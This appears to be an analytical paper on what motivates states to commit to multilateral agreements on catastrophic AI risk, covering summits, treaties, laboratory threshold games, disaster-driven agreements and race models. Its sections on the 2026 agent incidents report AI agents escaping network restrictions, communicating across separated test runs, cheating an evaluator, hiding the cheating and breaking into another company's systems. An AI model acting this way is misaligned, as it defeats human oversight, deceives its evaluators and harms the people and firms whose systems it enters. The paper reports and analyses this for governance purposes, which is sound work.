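# What motivates states to commit to multilateral action on catastrophic risk from AI

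## What counts as a commitment, and what has to be explained

Multilateral action on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) consists of governments' attempts to agree on how to keep the most capable AI systems from causing a disaster. Most of it began after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Since then, governments have held summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France, and several have founded AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals for international agreements made in those years and noted that many of the initiatives already under way rely on voluntary promises or broad principles.

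A commitment is a government's promise to other governments to do or refrain from something, whether or not it is legally binding. Commitments range from a paragraph in a summit communiqué to a treaty that lets foreign inspectors into a data centre.

### The danger, and why it crosses borders

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes death or disruption on a very large scale. It usually takes one of three forms. In misuse, someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance to build a biological weapon. In an accident, a system fails at a task that many lives depend on, such as running part of a power grid. In loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment commissioned by governments, classifies loss of control as a type of malfunction, alongside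 ordinary reliability failures. It also covers systemic risks such as job losses, which proposals for safety agreements mostly omit.

The evidence for these forms is uneven. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. For loss of control, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities, though they were improving in relevant areas. That conclusion rests on evidence from before December 2025, which is old in this field. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a November report whose writing group works mainly in Beijing, defines catastrophic and existential risks as widespread, hard to reverse and potentially a threat to humanity's long-term survival, and says the conditions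 that could trigger them remain poorly understood. The report does not speak for the Chinese government, but experts on both sides of the main rivalry in AI now describe the danger in similar terms.

Scholefield and colleagues collected three reasons from the literature why a state worried about AI risk cannot simply act alone. The harms cross borders, checking compliance takes cooperation because the supply chain for AI hardware is global, and states that fear falling behind one another may neglect safety. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, make the first problem worse, because a developer cannot recall them after release and users can strip out their safeguards. A state may therefore still face a dangerous model that it has banned at home.

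Suppose, for illustration, that five states each run an independent 2 per cent chance, over some period, of producing a catastrophe that reaches everybody. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. If one state stops altogether, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 per cent. That state bears the whole burden of stopping and still faces about four-fifths of the original risk, while the other four become slightly safer without giving anything up. Economists call benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden free-riding. If only two states posed the risk, one could remove about half of it by stopping, but only if its rival did not respond by moving faster or taking less care.

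### A scale of commitments

The weakest kind of commitment is the declaration, a signed political statement that creates no legal duty. An information-sharing arrangement requires a little more, because governments have to hand over material such as test results or accident reports. A common standard sets out how developers or regulators should behave, so outsiders can measure their conduct against it. One example is the voluntary code of conduct for AI developers that the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, produced in 2023 through its Hiroshima Process. A treaty is stronger still, because it is a written agreement between states that binds them in international law once it is in force for them.

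The highest level of commitment is a treaty with inspections, which let outsiders check whether a state is keeping its word. Nuclear technology has such a system, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as inspector, but for AI there are only proposals. Scholefield and colleagues would require audits of any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computing power, and would let a network of AI safety institutes pause development. Other proposals go further. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban building superintelligence.

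This ordering is by legal form, but even a binding treaty may require very little. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) explains that under a framework convention, for example, states first accept general and rather vague obligations, then specify them in later agreements called protocols. Governments also do not move steadily toward stronger commitments. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* recounts that the Hiroshima Process gained an updated reporting framework in May 2026, around a meeting of G7 ministers, but the G7 leaders then left the process out of their own texts. The leaders did discuss sharing information about AI incidents.

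### The Bletchley Declaration

The best-known declaration on the subject came out of the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union (EU) endorsed it, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, and New Zealand joined a year later. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) refers to "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. It names misuse and problems of control, and calls many AI risks "inherently international in nature".

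The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop "respective risk-based policies", support a research network and meet again in 2024. They also recognised that their approaches might differ according to national circumstances. No signatory accepted a limit on what its companies may build, and the text has no procedure for checking whether the signatories kept these promises. It did lead to the *International AI Safety Report*, which the governments at the summit started. That moved them one step up the scale, to sharing information.

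### The stages of a treaty, and the one AI treaty

A treaty can pass through seven stages: agenda, negotiation, signature, ratification, entry into force, compliance and withdrawal. The Framework Convention on AI from the Council of Europe (a human rights organisation separate from the EU) is about halfway through them.

The convention reached the agenda through the Council of Europe's own committees, one of which set out possible elements of a legal framework in December 2021. Ministers of the member states then ordered a text. According to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), eleven non-member states joined the negotiation, including the United States, Japan and Canada but not China. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers.

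The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. A government that signs shows that it means to join, but it is not bound until it ratifies, which means formally accepting the treaty, often after a vote in its legislature. The European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026. Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* still showed only one ratification, the EU's. A Council of Europe leaflet lists all G7 members as signatories, but the Dutch database has no separate entries for France, Germany and Italy,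 so the leaflet is correct only if they count through the EU.

The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. Four more ratifications are needed, and the EU does not count towards the three because it is not a member state. So far, the later stages are only set out in the text (Council of Europe, 2024). Each party would report on its implementation within two years and then periodically, and would set up or designate its own independent oversight body. There would be no international inspectors. A party could leave at any time with a little over three months' notice.

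Then there are the exemptions, all in Article 3:

- A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, though other international law still applies to them.
- National defence falls outside it entirely.
- So does research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
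- For private companies not acting on behalf of a public authority, each party chooses between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". The explanatory report accepts voluntary measures among these.

The research exemption matters most for frontier models, those at or near the most capable level of their time. On a plain reading, a company training such a model in its own data centre is doing research on a system not yet available for use, so the decision to build a model more capable than any before it would mostly fall outside the treaty. Parties must still exchange relevant information about risks that arise in research, and according to the explanatory report, a system should in principle comply once it is available, including in its design and development. But the convention is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its drafters did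 not intend it to create new human rights obligations. It is a binding treaty in form but is not yet in force, and it contains no limit on frontier development.

### The puzzle

Governments have called the danger potentially catastrophic, but none has accepted a binding limit on the development of frontier models. Later texts, including the Paris Declaration and the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, have not changed that. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025) called for governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no one may cross. In early December 2026, weeks before the deadline, there was no such agreement.

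Some governments take the danger from AI seriously and still hold back from multilateral action. Two arguments that there is little to explain are partly right, but neither accounts for these governments. The first is that slow progress is roughly what the Bletchley signatories promised, since they wrote of "potential" harm and undertook to identify it, understand it and act "as appropriate". The second, more cynical argument is that governments give up almost nothing by signing a declaration, so a signature is weak evidence of what they believe.

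Chatham House, the London policy institute, offers a fuller explanation. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and sees no reason to constrain them by international agreement when it could regulate them at home. China cannot accept verification of compliance if it gives third parties access to confidential model weights. Middle powers, meaning other states with some influence, worry more about getting access to the technology than about governing it. International institutions lack powers of enforcement, and governments do not agree on the basic facts of the risk. Chatham House concludes that serious governance may come only after a crisis. Its analysis describes present conditions and does not establish which obstacles would still block an agreement if the others disappeared.

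### A hypothesis with six conditions

Earlier agreements on other dangers make it possible to take the obstacles apart. The hypothesis to test is that a government joins a binding commitment on catastrophic AI risk, and stays in it, if:

1. it believes that the danger is serious and shared;
2. it expects to do better inside the agreement than outside;
3. it has enough assurance that its rivals comply;
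4. its domestic institutions consent;
5. someone creates the pressure and the occasion to act;
6. these conditions last.

It is a hypothesis about each government separately, and some governments matter more than others. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a summary of the proposal by Scholefield and colleagues, states that their treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

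Some commitments probably don't require every condition on the list. Belief may be unnecessary if the rewards are large enough. A state with no frontier developers, for example, might sign in return for chips or market access without forming a view on loss of control. Assurance matters less to a state that would have restrained itself anyway. Domestic consent is often a formality for declarations, which may be partly why governments sign so many. Durability is arguably just the other five conditions holding for longer.

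Nuclear history gives some reason to doubt that strength in one condition can make up for the lack of another. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put all dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Alarm was high and there was an unusual opening for agreement, yet the plan failed, partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. On one account in the review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 succeeded because by then the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. If that account is right, alarm and opportunity did not make up for a bad bargain in 1946. A crisis might not make up for missing assurance either. *Treaty-Following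 AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, warns that even an agreement motivated by genuine concern after an AI crisis would face the problems that monitoring is intrusive and promises to share benefits are hard to keep.

The list may also omit the ability to comply, since a government could meet all six conditions and still be unable to do what it had promised. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that most were relatively well prepared in institutions but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents.

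The second condition carries a different risk, that it is true by definition. Whenever a state joins, an observer can say afterwards that it must have expected to gain. Testing the claim requires evidence from before the decision, such as what the government thought it would have to give up under the agreement, or a comparison with states in a similar position that stayed out.

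## Belief in the danger: scientific advice, accidents and crises

A government that takes catastrophic AI risk seriously may hold up to three beliefs: that the harm is possible, that it would reach its own people, and that it could come soon enough to concern the ministers now in office. The Bletchley signatories expressed the first belief and, by calling the risks international, partly expressed the second, but they did not say when the harm might occur.

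How much effort a government can justify depends on what it believes about the danger. If it thinks a disaster is possible, it has reason to pay for research and send someone to summits, which is roughly what most governments have done about AI. If it thinks the disaster would reach its own territory, it also has reason to care what other states build. But if it expects the harm in thirty years, it has to weigh acting now against other priorities and against waiting for better information. A demanding commitment today therefore looks sensible mainly when the harm seems close.

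Ministers rarely have the training to judge any of this themselves. They learn it from experts, or from something going badly wrong.

### How experts persuade governments

The standard account of expert influence comes from the political scientist Peter Haas, who set it out in the journal *International Organization* in 1992. Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who advise governments on a problem and agree on what causes it, how to test claims about it, the values at stake and the practical purpose of their work. Economists as a whole would not qualify, despite sharing a profession, because they often disagree about causes and remedies.

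Leaders facing a new and technical problem often don't know where their own interests lie, so they ask experts for advice, and those experts can shape what the government decides it wants. Their influence lasts if they take jobs in ministries and international secretariats. Because the experts' network crosses borders, governments that consult it separately tend to arrive at negotiations with compatible ideas. Haas's best-known example was pollution in the Mediterranean, where governments on poor terms with one another signed a convention in 1976 with the help of marine scientists from around the region. Algeria at first regarded pollution control as a threat to its development, and Haas credited experts inside its administration with changing its position.

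On this account, experts have the most influence when they agree with each other, have access to decision-makers, appear independent, and reach a government before it has formed a view. The last condition is hard to meet for AI because the US and Chinese governments already have firm views about the value of leading in the technology. Experts there have to overturn an existing view of the national interest, which is harder than supplying one.

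The theory itself is also open to objection, because governments choose which experts to listen to and may choose those whose advice suits them. On ozone, the science and the commercial interests of the main chemical producer eventually supported the same policy, so it is hard to say how much the scientists achieved on their own.

### The threshold experiments

Even unanimous expert advice may not be enough to make states act if the experts cannot say where the danger begins. The best evidence comes from *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), in which two economists ran a laboratory game about avoiding a shared catastrophe. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and put them in groups of ten. Climate change motivated the game, but the players did not know that.

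Each player had €11 to spend on chips, plus €20 set aside so that nobody could lose money overall. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each, to represent cheap and expensive ways of cutting emissions. Every chip bought paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

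When the threshold is known, players do better by keeping the bargain. An equal share of 150 is 15 chips, which costs €6 (ten cheap chips and five expensive ones). If the other nine players have bought 135 between them, the tenth can save €6 by buying nothing, but then loses €15 in the catastrophe and another €0.75 in payments from the missing chips. The group can still fail if everyone expects the others to buy nothing. So the players mainly need to coordinate, and talking helps them do it.

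If the threshold instead lies somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, with every value equally likely, the safest and collectively best choice is to buy 200. But each chip between 100 and 200 cuts the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the usual €0.05 added, a player who pays €1 for a chip gets €0.20 back, while the ten players together get €2. This makes free-riding attractive even though the group gains from every extra chip, a situation game theorists call a prisoners' dilemma.

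Barrett and Dannenberg ran four versions of the game, with ten groups in each. In two versions the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20. A spinning wheel determined the unknown values after everyone had bought their chips.

| Uncertain element | Average target proposed | Average chips bought per group | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 151.9 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
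| Size of the loss | 149.1 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166.3 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167.0 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

In each of the two groups that failed with a known threshold, a single player had bought far fewer chips than promised. With an uncertain threshold, 16 of the 20 groups made catastrophe certain, and the other four had at most a 20 per cent chance of avoiding it. Yet the groups with an uncertain threshold had proposed higher targets than those with a known one, and had pledged about 16 chips per player before buying about half that. Around four in five of their players gave less than they had pledged, compared with one in fifty when the threshold was known. This is a reason to be careful about treating ambitious AI declarations as a sign of what states will do.

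According to a second study, Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), theory predicts that collective action should succeed when uncertainty about the threshold is below a certain level and fail when it is above. The payoffs of the 2012 game illustrate why. An expensive chip repays its buyer only if €15 divided by the width of the range, plus €0.05, comes to at least €1, so the range can be no wider than about 16 chips. In the first study it was 100 wide. Barrett and Dannenberg found in the laboratory that behaviour was highly sensitive to uncertainty around the predicted level. If governments behave in the same way, scientists could narrow their estimates for years with no visible effect on diplomacy, and then a small further improvement could change a great deal.

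A later paper, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, reviews this literature and notes that people still cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with none. All of this evidence comes from experiments in which students played for a few euros. The players were equals, decided only once, and had no legislature or army to consider.

### AI has no agreed threshold

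The students knew the range and the odds, but for AI, experts have not agreed on what to measure, let alone on the value at which it becomes dangerous. The threshold might be an amount of computing power, a particular capability such as designing a pathogen, or a degree of independence from human control. Other experiments with similar games have found that cooperation suffers especially when players don't know the probabilities either.

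Governments could agree on a limit, as the campaign for AI red lines has asked them to. But a state that trains a model slightly above that limit may suffer nothing, and it knows this, whereas in the game every player automatically lost €15 if the group fell short of 150 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg suspect that climate negotiators wanted science to set their threshold because a limit chosen by politicians would not be credible. An agreed limit could still make cheating easier to recognise, but penalties would have to motivate states to comply, as fear of the loss motivated players in the laboratory.

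AI also differs from climate change in that a single developer might cause a catastrophe by building a system that nobody can control, whereas emissions add up across countries. That makes cooperation more fragile, as in the 2012 experiment, where two players caused their groups to fail. But the number of major players in AI is small. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), set up by the United Nations (UN), cites estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. Two states can negotiate more easily than ten if they are willing to.

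Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation in the experiment, so governments may not need to settle whether an AI disaster would kill thousands or everyone. But the smallest possible loss was €10, well above the €6 it cost to avoid it, so players never had to wonder whether the catastrophe was real. Some AI experts do doubt that the danger is real, and the experiment cannot show how governments would act given such doubt.

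### Scientific advice on AI

Two international bodies now assess the evidence for governments. The older one produces the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report reviews evidence but does not recommend policy.

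An interim version, which the UK government published in 2024, recorded that experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. By July 2026 the UN panel described progress as sustained and in places accelerating. It cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. There is now less dispute about whether the systems are becoming more capable, and more about what their behaviour means.

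The UN panel is newer and has a broader political base. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February, by 117 votes to 2. According to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026), China and Russia voted in favour, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The members include two Americans, two Chinese and one Russian, all serving in a personal capacity. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel covers only non-military AI and may not tell governments what to do.

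The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July 2026, in time for a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva that month. The panel wrote that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own towards a goal, will obey their instructions, and that evidence of disobedience is accumulating. It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, so their governments have to take any belief about the danger on trust. According to the panel's press release (2026), waiting is risky because conclusive evidence may arrive only when there is no longer time to respond.

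The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave its sharpest warning on 21 September 2026, after AI agents at the American developer OpenAI had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the incident as heads of government gathered in New York. Researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: an AI system has a goal that conflicts with its developers' intentions, it is able to pursue that goal, and its environment lets it do so. Bengio said that all three had now been present together in a real system outside the laboratory. The panel accepted that the immediate lesson was about careless cybersecurity, but it was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what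 they have done.

These warnings most strongly support the first of the three beliefs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also addressed the second, noting that a local failure could spread across borders and suggesting that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security. It offered very little on the third, and said so. Its summary of the brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* gave no estimate of how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The panel could hardly have given one with the evidence it had, but how near the danger is matters most to a government deciding whether to make sacrifices.

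Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject the panel's reading of the incident in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, arguing that the system did what its developer had built it to do. They argue that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, takes away the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforces its rules weakly. In their view, talk of loss of control moves the blame from the company to the model, and ordinary corporate liability is enough reason to act without relying on contested claims about catastrophe. They also point out that, according to the panel itself, some experts find human extinction plausible while others dismiss it as highly unlikely.

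A government's choice between these readings affects whether it needs a treaty. If the incident was a failure of corporate security, courts and regulators in the developer's country can deal with it. If common training methods produce the behaviour, any developer that uses them may have the same problem, and a state cannot protect itself by punishing its own companies. Both could be true, since a company may contain its agents badly and also have trained them to misbehave. Two other AI companies disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards, which is some evidence for a general cause, though rival companies may share bad security habits as well as training methods. Tucker and colleagues suspect that companies advertise such failures because they make the models sound powerful.

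In Haas's terms, the panel is not yet an epistemic community. Its members are supposed to document disagreement as well as consensus, none has to endorse every finding, and its mandate rules out a common policy project. Its access to the two governments that matter most is also uneven, given the American vote. Agreement between the two bodies is less independent than it might seem, because Bengio leads both.

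Critics have also attacked the panel's independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel has close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses. Such ties give an unwilling government a reason to ignore the panel's findings, even if they are correct.

### Do disasters produce agreements?

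An accident might make the danger seem near if experts cannot. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible accident or crisis that moves a problem up the agenda. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that global AI governance may need one before it can move quickly. Chernobyl is the best example in support of that view.

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government kept quiet until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Five months later, on 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One requires a state to warn others of an accident that could spread radioactive material across borders. The other sets out how states ask for help and give it. The warning convention entered into force within about a month.

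Governments agreed on conventions quickly after Chernobyl, in large part because much of the preparation was already done. Both Cold War blocs belonged to the IAEA, and the drafters could start from the voluntary guidelines on emergency assistance and accident reporting that it had published in 1984 and 1985. Nobody could seriously dispute where the fallout had come from. The conventions also required little of states. They put no limit on how anyone built or ran a reactor, and they let states decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Governments took until 1994, eight years after Chernobyl, to adopt a convention on the safety of reactors themselves. That convention relies on national reports and peer review, and its rules for preventing accidents are much softer than the earlier rules for responding to them.

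The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to action just as fast, though at first only between the United States and the Soviet Union. During the crisis, messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, known as the hotline. It was cheap and addressed a problem both had just experienced. On 5 August they and the United Kingdom signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

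Concern about fallout, as well as fear of war, led to the test ban. The ban's origins went back to 1954, when fallout from an American test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and one of its crew died. From 1958 researchers in St Louis collected baby teeth and found that levels of strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, had been rising. This made American parents see fallout as a danger to their own families. Talks on a test ban also began in 1958 but stalled over inspections of underground tests. The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by allowing underground tests to continue, and the United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 nuclear tests after signing it. By the time of the treaty, fallout research had established that testing caused real harm at home, the crisis had made nuclear danger feel close, and the negotiators had a less demanding version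 of an old proposal ready.

Covid-19 did far more damage than either event, but the diplomatic response was far slower. In March 2021 more than twenty leaders called for a treaty on pandemics. The World Health Assembly, the governing body of the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but postponed signature until members adopted an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the products developed from them. The target date for the annex was May 2026. The agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect, and it was not in force in December 2026. The United States withdrew from the negotiations, and in January 2026 it left the WHO.

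An institution already existed in that case, but states still argue about where the virus came from, and in 2021 they had no draft to work with. The main obstacle was how to distribute medical supplies. Under the agreement, manufacturers would make about 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic, which matters a good deal to countries with large drug companies. Governments moved faster on a more modest step, amending their existing health regulations in June 2024. The changes took effect in September 2025.

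The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan is a useful comparison with Chernobyl because it was the same type of accident and involved the same institution. Switzerland proposed a binding change to the convention on reactor safety that could have required expensive work on old reactors. The United States and Russia were among the states that opposed it, and in 2015 governments settled for a declaration.

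| Event | Existing institution or talks | Clear cause | Ready proposal | Cost to main powers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Test-ban talks since 1958 | Yes | Yes | Low | Hotline and partial test ban within ten months |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | IAEA | Yes | Yes | Low | Two conventions in five months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | IAEA | Yes | Yes, by 2013 | High | Declaration in 2015 |
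| Covid-19, 2020 | WHO | Disputed | No | High | Agreement adopted in 2025, not in force |

Four cases cannot prove that these are the right conditions, and people who write about disasters and treaties tend to remember the disasters that a treaty followed. A better test starts from a list of disasters and counts the treaties. Six well-known nuclear accidents rate five or higher on the seven-point international scale: Kyshtym in the Soviet Union and Windscale in England in 1957, Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986, Goiânia in Brazil in 1987, and Fukushima. Only Chernobyl led to new treaties within a year. The Soviet authorities concealed Kyshtym, so it could hardly change anyone's mind abroad. The damage from Three Mile Island stayed within one country, and Americans could fix most of what had gone wrong through their own regulator.

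Some agreements have needed no disaster. Governments concluded the Outer Space Treaty in 1967, before anyone had put a nuclear weapon into orbit. A crisis is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an agreement. Disasters seem instead to speed up agreements that are already half written and place little burden on states. Observers may partly be judging that burden in hindsight, because a treaty looks undemanding once the great powers have signed it. The Fukushima case partly answers this concern, because opponents of Switzerland's proposal complained about the burden before the vote.

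### The agent incidents of 2026

AI has had a mild focusing event of its own. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around restrictions on their network access. According to the UN panel, they communicated between test runs that were meant to stay separate, cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the agents' individual steps.

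Five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion, OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. The companies disclosed limited damage. Scientific American reported that the intruder reached several credentials and some internal datasets, and that Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to its public models. OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*). This admission carries some weight, although Tucker and colleagues would call it marketing.

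The incident clearly favoured multilateral action more than the earlier cases in one respect, because everyone knew within a week whose agents had done it, even if experts still argue about why. But there was no counterpart to the IAEA. The UN panel can assess an incident, but it cannot draft a convention or send inspectors. Several treaty proposals exist, but the main powers have not worked together on any of them. Nobody died, and both companies are based in the United States, so few foreign governments could point to harm at home.

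The burden on governments depends on what they want to agree. A duty to tell other states about serious AI incidents would resemble the 1986 convention on notification of nuclear accidents, and would place relatively little burden on the leading powers. The panel gave a reason for such a duty: no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. A limit on training frontier models would be closer to the rules on reactor safety, or to the Swiss proposal. Judging by the record of nuclear accidents, even a much worse AI incident would lead more easily to a notification duty than to a limit on training.

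Governments did refer to the incidents, most clearly in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the joint statement led by Finland and Norway and published on the same day as the panel's warning. Its 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, wrote that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", but named no company. They also cited warnings from scientists and executives as a reason to act, so it is unclear from the text whether they would have signed without the incidents.

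The reaction in the United States was mostly domestic. 80,000 Hours lists questions from members of Congress and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September and asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI the day before. Neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian statement.

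## National interest: when restraint pays

A government can accept every warning about AI and still conclude that it would do better outside an agreement, because it expects income, security and influence from the technology and has to guess what its rivals will do if it holds back. Its decision depends heavily on how large it thinks the risk is, since two rivals who fear a small risk face a different kind of problem from two who fear a large one.

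### Three games

Suppose two states can each race to build more capable AI or restrain themselves. The numbers are only illustrative. If either state races, there is a probability q of a disaster that gives each state a payoff of −100. If there is no disaster, each gets 50 when both have raced, but when only one has raced, it gets 90 and its rival gets 10. If both restrain themselves, there is no disaster and each gets 40. A state's expected payoff is therefore 50 − 150q when both race, 90 − 190q when only it races, and 10 − 110q when only its rival races.

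| Chance of disaster (q) | Both restrain | Both race | Race alone | Restrain alone | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 42.5 | 80.5 | 4.5 | Deadlock |
| 15% | 40 | 27.5 | 61.5 | −6.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 40% | 40 | −10 | 14 | −34 | Stag hunt |

When q is below about 7 per cent, each state would rather both race than both stop. Game theorists call this deadlock. Diplomats can do little about it, because neither state wants the mutual stop that a treaty would bring.

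Between 7 and 26 per cent, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. At 15 per cent, each state prefers joint restraint, worth 40, to a joint race, worth 27.5. But a state that cheats on a restrained rival gets 61.5, and a state whose rival is racing does better by racing too. So each races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up worse off than under joint restraint. A treaty could help them, but only if it removed the gain from cheating, which requires a way to detect it.

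When the risk is above 26 per cent, a state no longer gains by cheating. At 40 per cent, a state that races against a restrained rival gets 14, when it could have had 40 by holding back too. This is a stag hunt, named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them may run off after a hare. Each state holds back if it expects its rival to do the same, but still does better by racing if it expects its rival to race. It needs less trust as the risk rises. At 30 per cent it has to be at least 80 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, and at 40 per cent about 48 per cent sure.

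The boundaries depend on how bad the disaster is assumed to be. If it meant a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, deadlock would end at a probability of about 1 per cent and the stag hunt would begin at 4.6 per cent, so a government that fears extinction may want to restrain itself at a probability where another government would still race. The two states also have to roughly agree on the risk. If one believes it is 5 per cent and the other 40 per cent, the first will race whatever the second does, and the second, knowing this, will race too.

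The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. A state whose rival is racing therefore faces the same risk of disaster whether or not it races too, so racing is always its better choice. If a single racer created only half as much danger as two, a state would do better to hold back even while its rival raced, once q for two racers exceeded about 42 per cent.

### What recent models of the AI race assume

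Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, generalises the result that the cost of a disaster drops out of the decision. In the model, two players are already racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do, and each decides when to deploy it. Because a catastrophe would hit both equally, its size doesn't affect the choice between deploying and waiting. Under some conditions, which Tan calls the suicide region, rational players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse catastrophe widens this region. Tan also concludes that smaller accidents would not slow the race, because the winner's prize would remain.

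This is the most pessimistic of the recent models, and it depends on the strong assumptions that the winner takes nearly everything and that a player who waits gets no protection from the other's mistakes. Tan's remedies include sharing the winner's gains, which would eliminate the suicide region if the share were large enough.

In other models, a large danger can restrain the players. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, found that the dilemma becomes a coordination game once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since players in the RAND model choose before a race begins, whereas in Tan's model the rival is already accelerating. If that is right, waiting for the danger to become obvious could be a serious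 mistake, because by then governments may be in the situation Tan models.

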